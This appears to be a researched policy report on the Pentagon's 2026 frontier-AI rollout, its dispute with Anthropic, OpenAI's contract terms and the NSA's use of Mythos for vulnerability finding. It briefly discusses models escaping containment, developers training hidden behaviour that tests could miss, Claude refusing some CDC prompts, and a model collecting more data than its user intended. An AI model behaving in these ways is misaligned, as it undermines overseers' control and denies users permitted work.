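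Many of the agents may also do little. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) lists Google's examples, which include drafting award submissions, writing up action items from team calls and breaking a project into a checklist. An agent that drafts an award submission could be little more than a saved set of instructions, and the Pentagon's announcement used the milder phrase "custom AI assistants". However, Kliger told Nextgov that the models were changing from a chat window into a platform that "can run tasks on its own". The public figures do not show how many of the 100,000 agents work that way.

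It is also hard to tell how much of this use is voluntary. Kliger called the growth "organic" and said the department was not prescriptive about how people used the tools. On the same day, Jacob Glassman, another research official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. He also said staff were under pressure to use it, in a department that had lost many experienced people and was busy with the war in Iran. At the launch, Hegseth had told the whole workforce to use AI every day.

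The Pentagon also removed some of the alternatives. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that the Air Force was retiring NIPRGPT, its older chatbot, and that the Navy had made GenAI.mil mandatory. The Army kept its earlier tools available. In June, the Pentagon's AI office moved GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the portal, partly so that more people would see it (CDAO (2026)). After that, counts of frontier AI users may have included people who only wanted to look up a regulation.

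The totals are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon can get a frontier model to most of its workforce, but much weaker evidence that the workforce prefers to use one. The half a million near-daily users are stronger evidence of preference, because someone merely complying with an order could log in only occasionally.

### How far behind the portal runs

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*). ChatGPT Mil opened with that model on 31 August, 179 days later, almost six times the 30-day target. By then OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5.6, which became generally available on 9 July (Polinder, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*). The Pentagon would have had to deploy GPT-5.6 by 8 August to meet the target for that model.

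Google came closer to the target. Its commercial customers got Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and Karen Dahut, the head of its public-sector business, told Nextgov in April that GenAI.mil users were getting it "only eight weeks behind". That is about 56 days, nearly twice the target, but defence staff had already been using a preview version for several weeks. If the preview began four weeks before the full release on GenAI.mil, they first had the model about 28 days after commercial customers did, and the Pentagon could claim to have met the target.

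| Model | Public release | On GenAI.mil | Lag | Beyond the 30-day target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Late April 2026, after a preview | About 56 days | About 26 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 179 days | 149 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Not yet available on 31 August | At least 53 days | At least 23 days |
| Grok | Version not announced | 31 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

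The Pentagon's account of the launch, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez), does not give a version number for Grok. Grok arrived about eight months after the agreement to add it, but this integration time does not indicate the model's age.

A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that staff would "soon" be able to use GPT-5.6 Terra. This upgrade would give ChatGPT Mil users OpenAI's second-best model, although the source called it the company's most advanced. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) identifies Sol as the flagship and describes Terra as "a balanced model for everyday work", about as capable as GPT-5.5 at half the price.

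The portal probably has Terra rather than Sol because of cost and the routine nature of the work, though this could be a small example of a government accepting less capability. OpenAI does not market Terra as less agentic than Sol, and no one has said publicly whether the Pentagon could have had Sol on the portal instead.

### Why approval takes months

Google had a head start because its commercial cloud already held the Pentagon's IL5 authorisation when GenAI.mil opened (Google Cloud, 2025). Dahut said the company protects government data with software controls inside that commercial cloud, while some competitors use physically separate data centres. Google can therefore add new Gemini models to an environment the Pentagon has already approved.

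OpenAI needed a new environment because the Pentagon did not want its sensitive data on a commercial model. A former defence official involved in such tests described the preparation to Nextgov/FCW as "arduous". Officials have to find enough computing power, keep track of each user's security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask it. The system must also pass the DISA and National Security Agency checks, which cover escape by the model as well as intrusion.

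This work took from February to the end of August. In June an OpenAI official still expected to launch in "early July", according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, so the last stage overran by about eight weeks. Most of the remaining delay probably came from requirements particular to the Pentagon, since other federal staff could already use GPT-5.4 through Amazon's government cloud in June.

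The 179 days therefore reflect the work of building an environment for the first time more than the work of approving a model. OpenAI had not released GPT-5.4 when the work began, so the model must have been added partway through. Microsoft, which already had approved classified clouds, needed only 35 days to get GPT-5.2 onto them. The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Terra will be a fairer test of the 30-day target, because OpenAI can now reuse the environment it built.

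A slow first approval also protects companies that are already approved. A new developer selling a conservative tier would face the same six or seven months of preparation as OpenAI did, while Google and OpenAI updated their models in approved environments. If Google or OpenAI offered such a tier, it could probably use its existing environment and avoid most of the wait.

In principle, the escape tests could help such a product, because a model that is bad at working alone should be easier to contain, and the NSA might be able to approve it with less testing. But no official has publicly described a faster route for less agentic models, and most of the preparation concerns data, users and computing power, which would be the same however agentic the model is.

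### Restraint or a slow approval process

Some features of the portal look like restraint. ChatGPT Mil launched mainly as a tool for chat and working with files, and officials did not want to use the portal's models for combat. The NSA's tests also show that someone in government takes the possibility of escape seriously.

The limits on ChatGPT Mil look temporary, since the Department of War promised more features and Gemini already offered agents on GenAI.mil. In July, an officer from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) taught sailors at Pearl Harbor how to build agents.

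The model behind the chat window, GPT-5.4, was built to work as an agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026) lists among its new features "native computer use", meaning that the model can operate a computer itself, and a reworked system for calling tools. The Pentagon provided the model through a restricted interface, and it can lift the restriction without changing the model.

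GenAI.mil is poorly suited to combat because it is approved only for unclassified data, and most information about targets and operations is classified. Officials who keep combat off the portal give up very little, since the Pentagon is looking for other tools for that purpose. Mazol also said that the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which have even tighter controls. Keeping those models away from combat too would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

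The Pentagon treated OpenAI's environment and the agents very differently, which is the best evidence that it had no general preference for restraint. The environment took more than six months to prepare. During those months, staff built 100,000 agents with Google's tool in about six weeks, and by late June CDAO was counting "hundreds of thousands". Nobody could have given each agent a serious security review in that time. According to Nextgov, the agents are authorised to work with IL5 data, and this authorisation presumably comes with the platform.

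So the approval process is strict about where data can go but apparently quite relaxed about what an agent does inside those boundaries. This may be reasonable for agents that draft meeting notes. Figures on mistakes or unauthorised actions would make that easier to judge, but the Pentagon's announcements give the numbers of users, prompts and agents instead. If one session in 1,000 had included an unauthorised action, there would have been about 870 such sessions among the 870,000 held by late May. Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" even for the time saved.

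Officials have instead offered examples. Nextgov reports that someone at Navy Recruiting Command built a personnel database in three months when it would otherwise have taken several years. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the time to draft contract documents from weeks to hours. Glassman told a conference about an understaffed team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and called the result its best in five years. These examples make it plausible that the models save time, but officials chose them, and the team was judging its own report.

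By September 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wanted to be more selective about models because computing power was short. He told the conference where Mazol spoke that it "scares me" to see AI going into everything, "mainly because of capacity". He wanted models of the right size for each job, to reduce the cost of running them. This could lead the Pentagon to buy weaker models for simple tasks, but not necessarily less agentic ones, since a small model can also go through outcome-based RL. Graham reported that Stanley called a general slowdown in AI development "unilateral disarmament".

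### What staff thought, and which models they prefer

The launch confused many people. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers, and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether it was a hack. The Department of War had promised free training, but more than a week later staff said they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the portal until someone explained which tasks it was for.

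Others liked it at once. An infantry corporal used Gemini to write operating procedures for a whole company and found that it covered points he had missed, though he warned colleagues to check everything. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans got acceptable drafts that lacked military terms and included some generic filler. The senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the Army had received, and possibly the best.

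A defence official who knew the older tools well was much less impressed, and said people were "furious" that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT. The official objected mainly to Gemini's default use of web content, which the Pentagon had advertised as a way to reduce false answers. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources, and said ordinary users would not know to turn it off. ChatGPT Mil later came with an "Offline Search" feature that gives detailed citations, although nobody has said this was a response to the complaint.

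These complaints concern reliability and control over sources. Hardly anyone raised the danger of a model acting on its own, which is unsurprising because Agent Designer was still three months away. The corporal came closest when he said that AI should not be the only thing making decisions at any level of command, but he was thinking of officers letting a model decide for them, which they could also do with a chat model.

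Since 31 August, staff have been able to choose between three companies' models on one site, at no cost to themselves. Usage by model could show which they prefer, but the Pentagon has not published it. One official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text, and that people should have whichever they prefer for a task. Even full usage figures would be hard to interpret at first, because staff had almost nine months to get used to Gemini, which also offers agents. Those who stay with Gemini may do so for the agents, or just because all their files are there.

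The strongest preference on record is for Claude, which the portal does not have. Some military users already had Claude on other systems, and in March 2026 The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Pentagon staff and contractors considered it superior and were reluctant to give it up. A contractor in the same Reuters story, as WDEZ published it, called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor's praise could reflect Claude's capability, its reliability or both, but the remark about Grok suggests that some users care whether a model behaves predictably, which a conservative tier might offer.

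By May, the Pentagon was running its own comparison of AI models. It asked heavy AI users in five theatre commands, which run operations in different parts of the world, to find out which models best supported military operations. An official said in The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that tailoring prompts to each model improved the results. The official would not share rankings but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation. Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic's model, which Hegseth had already ordered them to stop using.

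## The dispute with Anthropic and the deals that followed

On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon decided to give up Claude, which Hegseth had praised three days earlier for its "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for some purposes that the law allows. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI and other rivals, which also sold ordinary frontier models. It gave up some capability, at least for a while, to gain freedom in how it used AI. Nobody involved seems to have offered it a more cautious model.

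### Two bans that existed only on paper

Anthropic's usage policy, the list of things customers agree not to do with Claude, was looser for the Pentagon than for the public. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), by January 2026 the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision.

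Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans, so they did not make Claude less agentic. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do. The model came with a tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything.

The Pentagon accepted the bans for two years. During that time, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Hegseth extended this demand to all AI suppliers. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording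 from early December to early March.

### The ultimatum and the removal order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, under which the government would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without the bans.

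Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on them six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

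Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. Judge Lin dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeals ruling, gives 6 March.

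Civilian agencies moved faster. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury and the State Department soon stopped using it too. The NNSA told its teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models. That presumably affected Livermore, where the whole staff had access to Claude.

The negotiators kept talking after Hegseth had signed. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memorandum that called Anthropic a "hostile party". Judge Lin found the message and the memorandum hard to reconcile.

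### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon had a good argument that it should decide what counts as "mass surveillance" or an "autonomous weapon", since neither term has a precise meaning. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported officials' view that they could not argue individual cases with a private company, and that the military has its own standards for how to use a tool it has bought.

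A ship's defences might have to fire on a swarm of attacking boats faster than an officer can approve each shot. The Pentagon may consider this lawful self-defence, while Anthropic may consider it lethal autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. This offered flexibility, but a commander under attack would have no time to call.

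The argument is stronger because the military depended heavily on Claude. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had questioned the testing of the 2025 purchases, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Claude was the "single most widely deployed AI system in the U.S. military". It was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence from many sensors into one picture. Joel Thayer of the think tank AFPI, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case, argued that a company may decline the government's business but may not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once it is embedded in military systems.

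Officials also pointed to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Afterwards, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and the company has suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

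Michael went further in his memorandum, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The evidence did not support this. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then made a better argument, that Anthropic could alter the next version before delivering it.

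This fear is harder to dismiss because only the developer controls how it trains a model, and training can produce behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before approving it, but their tests could easily miss such behaviour. The Pentagon could avoid the risk by keeping the version it has already tested, but then it would fall behind. Hegseth's 30-day target makes the Pentagon more dependent on the developer because new versions arrive more often.

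The Pentagon also worried about refusals. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But the agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem.

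### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main defense of its ban on lethal autonomous warfare, as Amodei put it to Michael, was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given the harm a mistake might do. He said his proposals came from knowing how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. A developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails, but it also has a reputation to protect.

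He gave two reasons for the surveillance ban. He argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. An agency that once lacked the staff to read millions of lawfully obtained records could now have a model read all of them. He also warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". That would be the kind of unauthorised action a conservative tier is supposed to make rarer.

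Anthropic was worried about some of the same dangers as the researchers who want less agentic models, but it proposed to forbid two uses of Claude rather than change the model. The Pentagon did not ask for a version that was worse at acting alone, and Anthropic did not offer one.

Anthropic could also say that the Pentagon had an easy alternative. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier if it disliked the terms. Popular AI (2026) argues in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that a customer can reject a vendor's terms, and a vendor can refuse a customer's demands, without either having to punish the other.

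The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. This weakens the argument about hidden changes, because OpenAI, Google and xAI could also train unwanted behaviour into their next models. The government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

The appeals court judges again discussed how hard AI models are to inspect when they heard arguments on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that "the model is still unpredictable". The Pentagon looked for a supplier it trusted more rather than a more predictable model, and the new supplier's models were just as hard to inspect.

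### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It filed one case in Judge Lin's court in San Francisco. The other went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave it sole authority to review decisions under a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The 2010 law at issue there covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work, and the government conceded that no law allowed him to forbid contractors from all business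 with Anthropic.

She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential and refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military AI purchases during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

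Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

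The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured regulating AI. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

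Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", and she read the word as requiring deception and an intent to subvert. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

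Her reading seems closer to the ordinary purpose of a law against sabotage. The majority's reading has a practical advantage, since a model that fails in battle does the same harm whatever its developer intended. But under that reading, almost any usage restriction built into a model could count as a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's main objection was that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that it was given less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations are, because the Pentagon gave it no chance to respond before the designation.

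In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition appears to have been made public by early December.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and GSA was again arranging discounts on it in the autumn. The Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. Administration officials have disagreed in public. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and Michael responded the next day that the designation still applied (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

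### Claude stayed in use for months

The Pentagon kept using Claude in its campaign in Iran after announcing that it was a security risk. Capital Brief, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that Claude remained a key part of the campaign through Maven, which was suggesting and ranking targets in real time. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to other models.

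*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of 5 October that the US military had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but the removal took longer because Claude was part of so many systems. Nine days later, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had confirmed this on American television. Maven now runs without Claude, and Sankar said that the change had not hampered operations.

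Officials were willing to keep Claude for about seven months, which is evidence that they did not expect Anthropic to sabotage it. They could fairly reply that removing it overnight in wartime would have been more dangerous than keeping it, and that Anthropic could not change the versions already installed. But that reply makes sense only if their fear was about future versions, which was not the argument Michael stressed in March.

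The delay also shows how hard it is to replace a model once people have built systems around it. If Sankar is right, the Pentagon lost little capability in the end. But Palantir sells Maven, so it has a reason not to say that the system got worse, and there is no public data comparing its performance before and after the change.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the designation. Under the agreement's three "red lines", the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The first two are close to the bans over which Anthropic had just lost its contracts, but the contract's wording and OpenAI's plan for enforcing it were different.

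| Issue | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No deliberate surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
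| High-stakes decisions | No separate ban | None where the same rules require a person's approval |
| Where the model runs | On classified networks, beyond Anthropic's reach | Only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| Company's role in use | Exceptions to the bans on request | Cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the government |

Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses even where the law allowed them, while OpenAI agreed to follow the law and the Pentagon's policies. The difference matters for autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every strike. OpenAI's contract language therefore does not clearly forbid a weapon that complies with the directive but fires without a person's approval.

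Critics doubted that the terms would restrain anyone. Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in a note to his staff on 27 February, though he later apologised for the note. Scientific American observed that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurriedly added surveillance limits after a backlash. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

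The amendment of 2 March improved the text. The original barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open how much monitoring was acceptable. The amendment prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including through personal data the government buys from companies. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the models. But because the ban covers only intentional surveillance, it does not address Amodei's worry that a model might collect more than its user meant it to.

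In response to the objection that the Pentagon could rewrite its policies, OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. The contract's text partly supports this. Its testing requirement cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, but its clause on human control mentions only "Department policy", without a date. The difference began to matter in practice in June, when Trump ordered a revision of the directive.

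OpenAI relied even more on cloud-only hosting. It would not install its models on edge devices, which are computers at the point of use, such as one inside a drone. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a computer, so its models could not power one. This is convincing for a drone that has lost its connection, but less so for command-centre software that picks targets and passes them to weapons elsewhere, because that software can use the cloud.

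Hosting also gave OpenAI more control over its models than Anthropic had ever had over Claude. OpenAI runs the safeguards, can update the classifiers that block requests, and says it can independently check whether anyone crosses a red line. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Michael's memorandum had warned against a vendor that could alter or withhold a model in use. Anthropic did not have that power, yet the Pentagon was expelling it over that concern while accepting these arrangements from OpenAI.

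The Pentagon could argue that OpenAI had less reason to interfere because it had agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes. That is plausible, but it means the decisive issue was whether the supplier accepted the military's authority, rather than whether it was technically able to interfere. Trump's June memorandum may have changed the situation again, since it forbids vendors to disable or materially change important models without the government's approval. It is unclear how that rule applies to OpenAI's classifiers.

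### The agreements of 1 May

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. On 1 May the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements for its classified networks, with suppliers including the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI. Hegseth's January instruction covered all contracts for AI services, so these agreements presumably allow any lawful use. They may not all include the safeguards OpenAI got.

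Having several suppliers reduces the leverage Anthropic once had. On many military systems, no competing model was installed alongside Claude. Built In overstates this when it describes Anthropic as having long been the only AI company that served classified users, since Microsoft had offered OpenAI's models on the top-secret cloud and Los Alamos had o3. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If one of these companies refused a future demand, the military could switch to another with much less disruption.

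The Pentagon broadened its choice of companies and terms, but no supplier is known to have offered a model with less outcome-based RL. A wider market could in principle support such a conservative tier, because an office with several approved suppliers can use one of them only for advice.

### Freedom of use in exchange for capability

The Pentagon had a real choice in February between Claude with two bans and rival models without them. It knew how the terms differed, and price does not seem to have mattered. The decision therefore meets more of the choice-set test than the 2025 purchases did. But the choice was about contract terms, and the options were much the same on the axis that matters for a conservative tier.

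The Pentagon gave up a model that many of its users preferred, and spent more than six months replacing it during a war. This shows that capability is not an absolute requirement, even for a department that had just made the newest models a purchasing criterion. It is harder to say how much capability the Pentagon was willing to lose, because Hegseth believed he had "many other vendors to choose from" and was replacing Claude with close competitors. A conservative tier might involve a much larger loss.

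Judge Lin's finding of retaliation makes the choice harder to interpret. If she is right, officials punished Anthropic partly because it had criticised them, so the choice is weak evidence of what AI they want. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the contract term was the real reason. If the majority is right, the choice did reflect a preference, but one about who sets the limits on military AI.

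A conservative tier would not challenge that authority, because a less agentic model can comply with the "any lawful use" rule. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon would refuse such a tier. It is some evidence of demand for agents, since officials would not let a supplier rule out the most autonomous military use, but they may only have wanted to keep the option open.

The dispute also shows that a developer can lose substantial revenue by writing safety restrictions into a contract. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. OpenAI won the work while keeping its technical safeguards.

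If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer could face some legal risk even for training a model to be cautious. The majority treated training choices as a possible way of denying a product's function, whatever the developer's motive. Openly selling a less agentic model would probably be safe, because the Pentagon would know what it was buying. But making the standard model more cautious in a new version, without telling the Pentagon, would be much closer to what the majority described.

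## The National Security Agency's use of Mythos

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's Claude from its systems, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using a stronger Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, which is useful to an agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks. The case is the clearest evidence that a high-stakes buyer may bend a policy to get a more capable model. But the account comes largely from anonymous officials, and a much weaker model might have been useless for this job.

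### What officials have confirmed

Axios' *Scoop* cited two unnamed sources who said that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One of them said that other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. How the NSA used it was unclear. Reuters repeated the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* but could not immediately verify it. The NSA's British counterparts have said publicly that they have access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

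The closest thing to official confirmation came from Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run a test together and that Mythos had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

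Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports a third version, from an official who told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to the official, the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a network to find its weak points.

These accounts differ about what Mythos achieved, but all describe US intelligence or security staff using it, so the original report is very likely true. The NSA declined to comment to the Associated Press. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly that "we want access to all the models", but he did not say which ones the agency already used, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

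Whether the NSA has used Mythos to attack anyone is less certain. In June, Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* relayed a report of offensive use. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, added that Anthropic's engineers were working directly with NSA officials and building custom applications. But in August, current and former officials told the *New York Times* that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

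### What Mythos offered

A large program can have millions of lines of code, far more than a team of specialists can read closely. A model working as an agent can go through all of it, guess where a mistake might be, run the program to test the guess, and try again. Outcome-based reinforcement learning suits this work well because the test usually has a clear result.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its "most capable yet for coding and agentic tasks", according to Reuters. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous frontier model.

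The size of Mythos's lead over its rivals is disputed. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models for security work, including open-source ones. They were asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic, so they had a reason to play down Mythos's lead. By August, Defense One was describing a growing family of models with similar capabilities from several developers. The NSA made its choice in April, when Mythos probably had a bigger lead.

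### A model the NSA could not simply buy

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, because it thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous. It gave access to about 40 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, but named only 12 of them. Business Today's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber model* (2026) describes the programme's purpose as defensive. If the reports of offensive use are right, the NSA either had separate terms or went beyond what Anthropic offered its other users. Defense One reports that the agency has "carveouts" with the company, which makes separate terms more likely.

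White House officials also objected when Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that they said the model could be misused and that a wider rollout would need more computing capacity. The concern about misuse had some basis, since unauthorised users had got into Mythos shortly after its release. Anthropic rejected the concern about capacity, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The programme later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

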